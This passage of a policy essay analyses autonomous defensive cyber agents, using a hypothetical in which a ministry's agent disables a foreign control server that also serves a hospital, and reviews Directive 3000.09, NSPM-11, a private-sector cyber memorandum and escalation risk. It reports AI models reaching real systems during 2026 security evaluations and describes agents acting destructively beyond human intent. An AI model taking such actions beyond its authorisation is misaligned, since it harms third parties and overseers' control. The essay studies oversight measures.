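The agent obeyed its rule. The fault is in the threshold, which was based only on whether the server was controlling malware, not on what else the server might be doing. Raising the threshold to 99.9% would have stopped the agent only until it found stronger evidence that the server was controlling malware.

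The ministry's government would have little legal defence. It has probably violated the sovereignty of the hospital's country, at least in the view of states that treat sovereignty as a binding rule. If patients died, the operation might also count as a use of force. It isn't a prohibited intervention, because nobody meant to coerce anyone. The government can't justify the operation as a countermeasure if the hospital's country did nothing wrong. A plea of necessity can excuse an act that affects an innocent state, but only if the act is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger, and the ministry had another way. In wartime, the hospital would also have special protection.

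The ministry could instead have blocked the address at its own boundary and isolated the 300 computers. This would have cut off the attackers' orders without affecting the hospital. It would also have given people time to find out whose server it was and contact the hospital, perhaps through its country's cyber emergency team. The first premise of the argument for control in advance, that some responses must come before a person can decide, is therefore much weaker for action outside the network, because containment inside it usually gives people time to decide.

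An exception might arise if the same server were about to order malware to shut down a power grid in ten minutes, with no way to warn the operator. Another might arise if a flood of traffic filled the ministry's connection before reaching any equipment the ministry controls, although its internet provider can often filter such traffic. For such cases, a better rule would let the agent check for signs of other users, then stop only the attackers' program and leave the rest of the server running.

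To check whether anyone else relies on the server, the agent may have to enter it, which some states would already regard as a violation. The check may also miss a hospital's computer, which can look like any other and may have an address registered to an internet provider. The rule should therefore require positive evidence that nobody else relies on the server, and the agent should ask a person when it has none.

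### Military rules and Directive 3000.09

Armed forces already act under limits that superiors set in advance. Rules of engagement set out when a unit may use force, against whom and with whose permission. American commanders, for instance, may defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. A hostile act on a network can be fairly easy to recognise, but hostile intent is harder because a scan for weak points could come from a foreign army, a criminal or a university research project.

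The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current version of Directive 3000.09, doesn't fill this gap because it doesn't apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". It therefore doesn't require a cyber agent to stop or ask for instructions if it can't finish its task within the intended time and area. Nor does it require senior officials to review and approve the agent before development and again before use, as they must for most new autonomous weapons.

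DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, said "a number of different policies" covered cyber systems and the department saw no need to add them to its guidance on autonomous weapons. He didn't name the policies. The law of war and the rules of engagement apply to cyber operations regardless. A classified presidential memorandum of 2018 dealt with who may approve offensive operations, and federal law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of sensitive cyber operations. The public parts of these arrangements cover who can authorise an operation more than how much software may decide during it.

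In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive but gave no instruction to include cyber systems. Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people still disagree about what an autonomous weapon is, even for physical weapons.

NSPM-11 covers cyber agents because it applies to all AI that the military and intelligence agencies adopt. It requires such AI to be controllable, which it defines as being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This is a weak safeguard for action abroad, because the ministry in the hospital case could monitor its agent perfectly and never learn what had happened on the wards.

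The memorandum also orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This prevents a supplier from switching off a defence in wartime, but the supplier also can't independently halt an agent that starts attacking the wrong servers, so the military needs its own stop switch.

Nguyen and Horowitz observe in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that NSPM-11 places accountability for AI in the chain of command rather than with outside regulators. Under the legal doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be guilty of war crimes committed by their subordinates if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine fits software awkwardly because a software agent can't commit a crime. The commander answers instead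 for the decision to release the agent. That decision would be hard to defend if tests had shown that the agent couldn't tell a hospital's server from any other.

### American companies and operations abroad

On 12 August 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that brings private companies into operations against foreign criminals. It followed a national strategy in March that promised companies incentives to disrupt hostile networks, according to Paul Weiss' *White House Establishes Program to Allow Private Sector to Engage*.

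*Fighting AI with AI* (Baldoni, 2026), an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, describes the White House memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) as allowing vetted companies to carry out surveillance of criminal groups. The memorandum also permits "Cyber Effects Operations", which can disrupt or destroy computer systems and the physical equipment they control.

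The companies act under the government's supervision and legal authority, so the memorandum doesn't give businesses a general right to hack back. Its main limits are these:

- Two directors, from the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security, must review every operation and approve it in writing before it begins.
- They can't approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack.
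- A company must stop and report if it finds that it has gone beyond what they approved, for example by hitting a computer in the United States.
- A company must report at once if it comes to believe that an approved operation may cause death, serious injury or a use of force.

Requiring written approval rules out a standing permission to disable whichever server attacks next. But the memorandum doesn't mention autonomous agents, so an approved operation could presumably include one that chooses its own steps. The directors had 60 days to write detailed procedures, which would be the natural place to limit such an agent.

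In the hospital case, the duty to stop might not apply. If the directors had approved disabling that server, the company would be acting within its approval, and the memorandum's examples of going too far all concern Americans and computers in the United States. The duty to report would apply only once the company had reason to think patients were in danger. A requirement to look for other users before seeking approval would protect the hospital better.

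The memorandum also treats a foreign group as independent of any government unless "clear intelligence" shows otherwise. Orrick's *White House releases cybercrime executive order and strategy document* (2026) reports that the March executive order, which preceded the memorandum, found that such groups often have foreign state support. State support is less than state direction, so the two documents are consistent. However, the presumption makes it easier to approve an operation against a group that a foreign government secretly runs, and that government may see the operation as an attack on itself. The presumption also has no effect on the sovereignty of the country where the server is located.

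Baldoni proposes a simpler division, in which governments would define thresholds in advance and companies could then take narrow, reversible steps on systems they control, such as revoking access or suspending an agent. Entering a hostile or third country's systems would need government authorisation. This correctly draws the line between blocking and disrupting. But authorisation alone wouldn't have protected the hospital, because an official who saw only "control server, 97%" would probably have approved the action.

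### Whether automated responses would escalate

If two states both let agents strike back, each response could provoke another before anyone intervened. Wilson and Donnelly, in *AI to AI Autonomous Cyber Warfare*, warn of "flash wars" too fast for human oversight. Haataja also thinks automatic counter-attacks could escalate a conflict at machine speed.

Suppose each response provokes an average of *r* new responses. If *r* is below 1, the exchange dies out after an average of 1/(1 − *r*) actions, counting the first, which is two actions if *r* is 0.5 and ten if it is 0.9. If *r* is 1.1 and each round takes ten seconds, the exchange averages about 180 actions in the first five minutes and is still growing.

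Nobody has measured *r* for real agents, and there is no public record of two states' defensive agents escalating a conflict by themselves. Wilson and Donnelly acknowledge that AI systems cannot currently wage fully autonomous warfare against each other. The usual comparison is with the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped send American share prices down and back up within about half an hour. The crash shows that automated systems can amplify each other's actions, but trading programs respond to prices and are not programmed to retaliate.

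Evidence from conflicts managed by people is more reassuring. Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness studied cyber incidents between rival states from 2001 to 2011 and found that they were rarer and milder than many had predicted. But that restraint may depend on officials taking days to decide whether to respond, and an automatic counter-attack removes that delay. The record is therefore weak evidence about what agents would do.

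There is better evidence that agents can act on other people's machines without anyone intending it, which is one way an exchange between two states could start. AI models did this in the summer of 2026, when they reached real systems during security evaluations. A third party could also start an exchange deliberately by making an attack on one state appear to come from the other.

A government can reduce the risk without knowing *r*. Blocking has no effect on the other side's systems, so that side's agent has nothing to retaliate against. If each state also capped its agent at three disruptive actions abroad a day, the two agents could carry out at most six in total before people had to decide whether to continue. The cap protects a state from its own agent's mistakes even if its rival adopts no cap, though the rival's agent could then keep attacking after the state's own agent had stopped.
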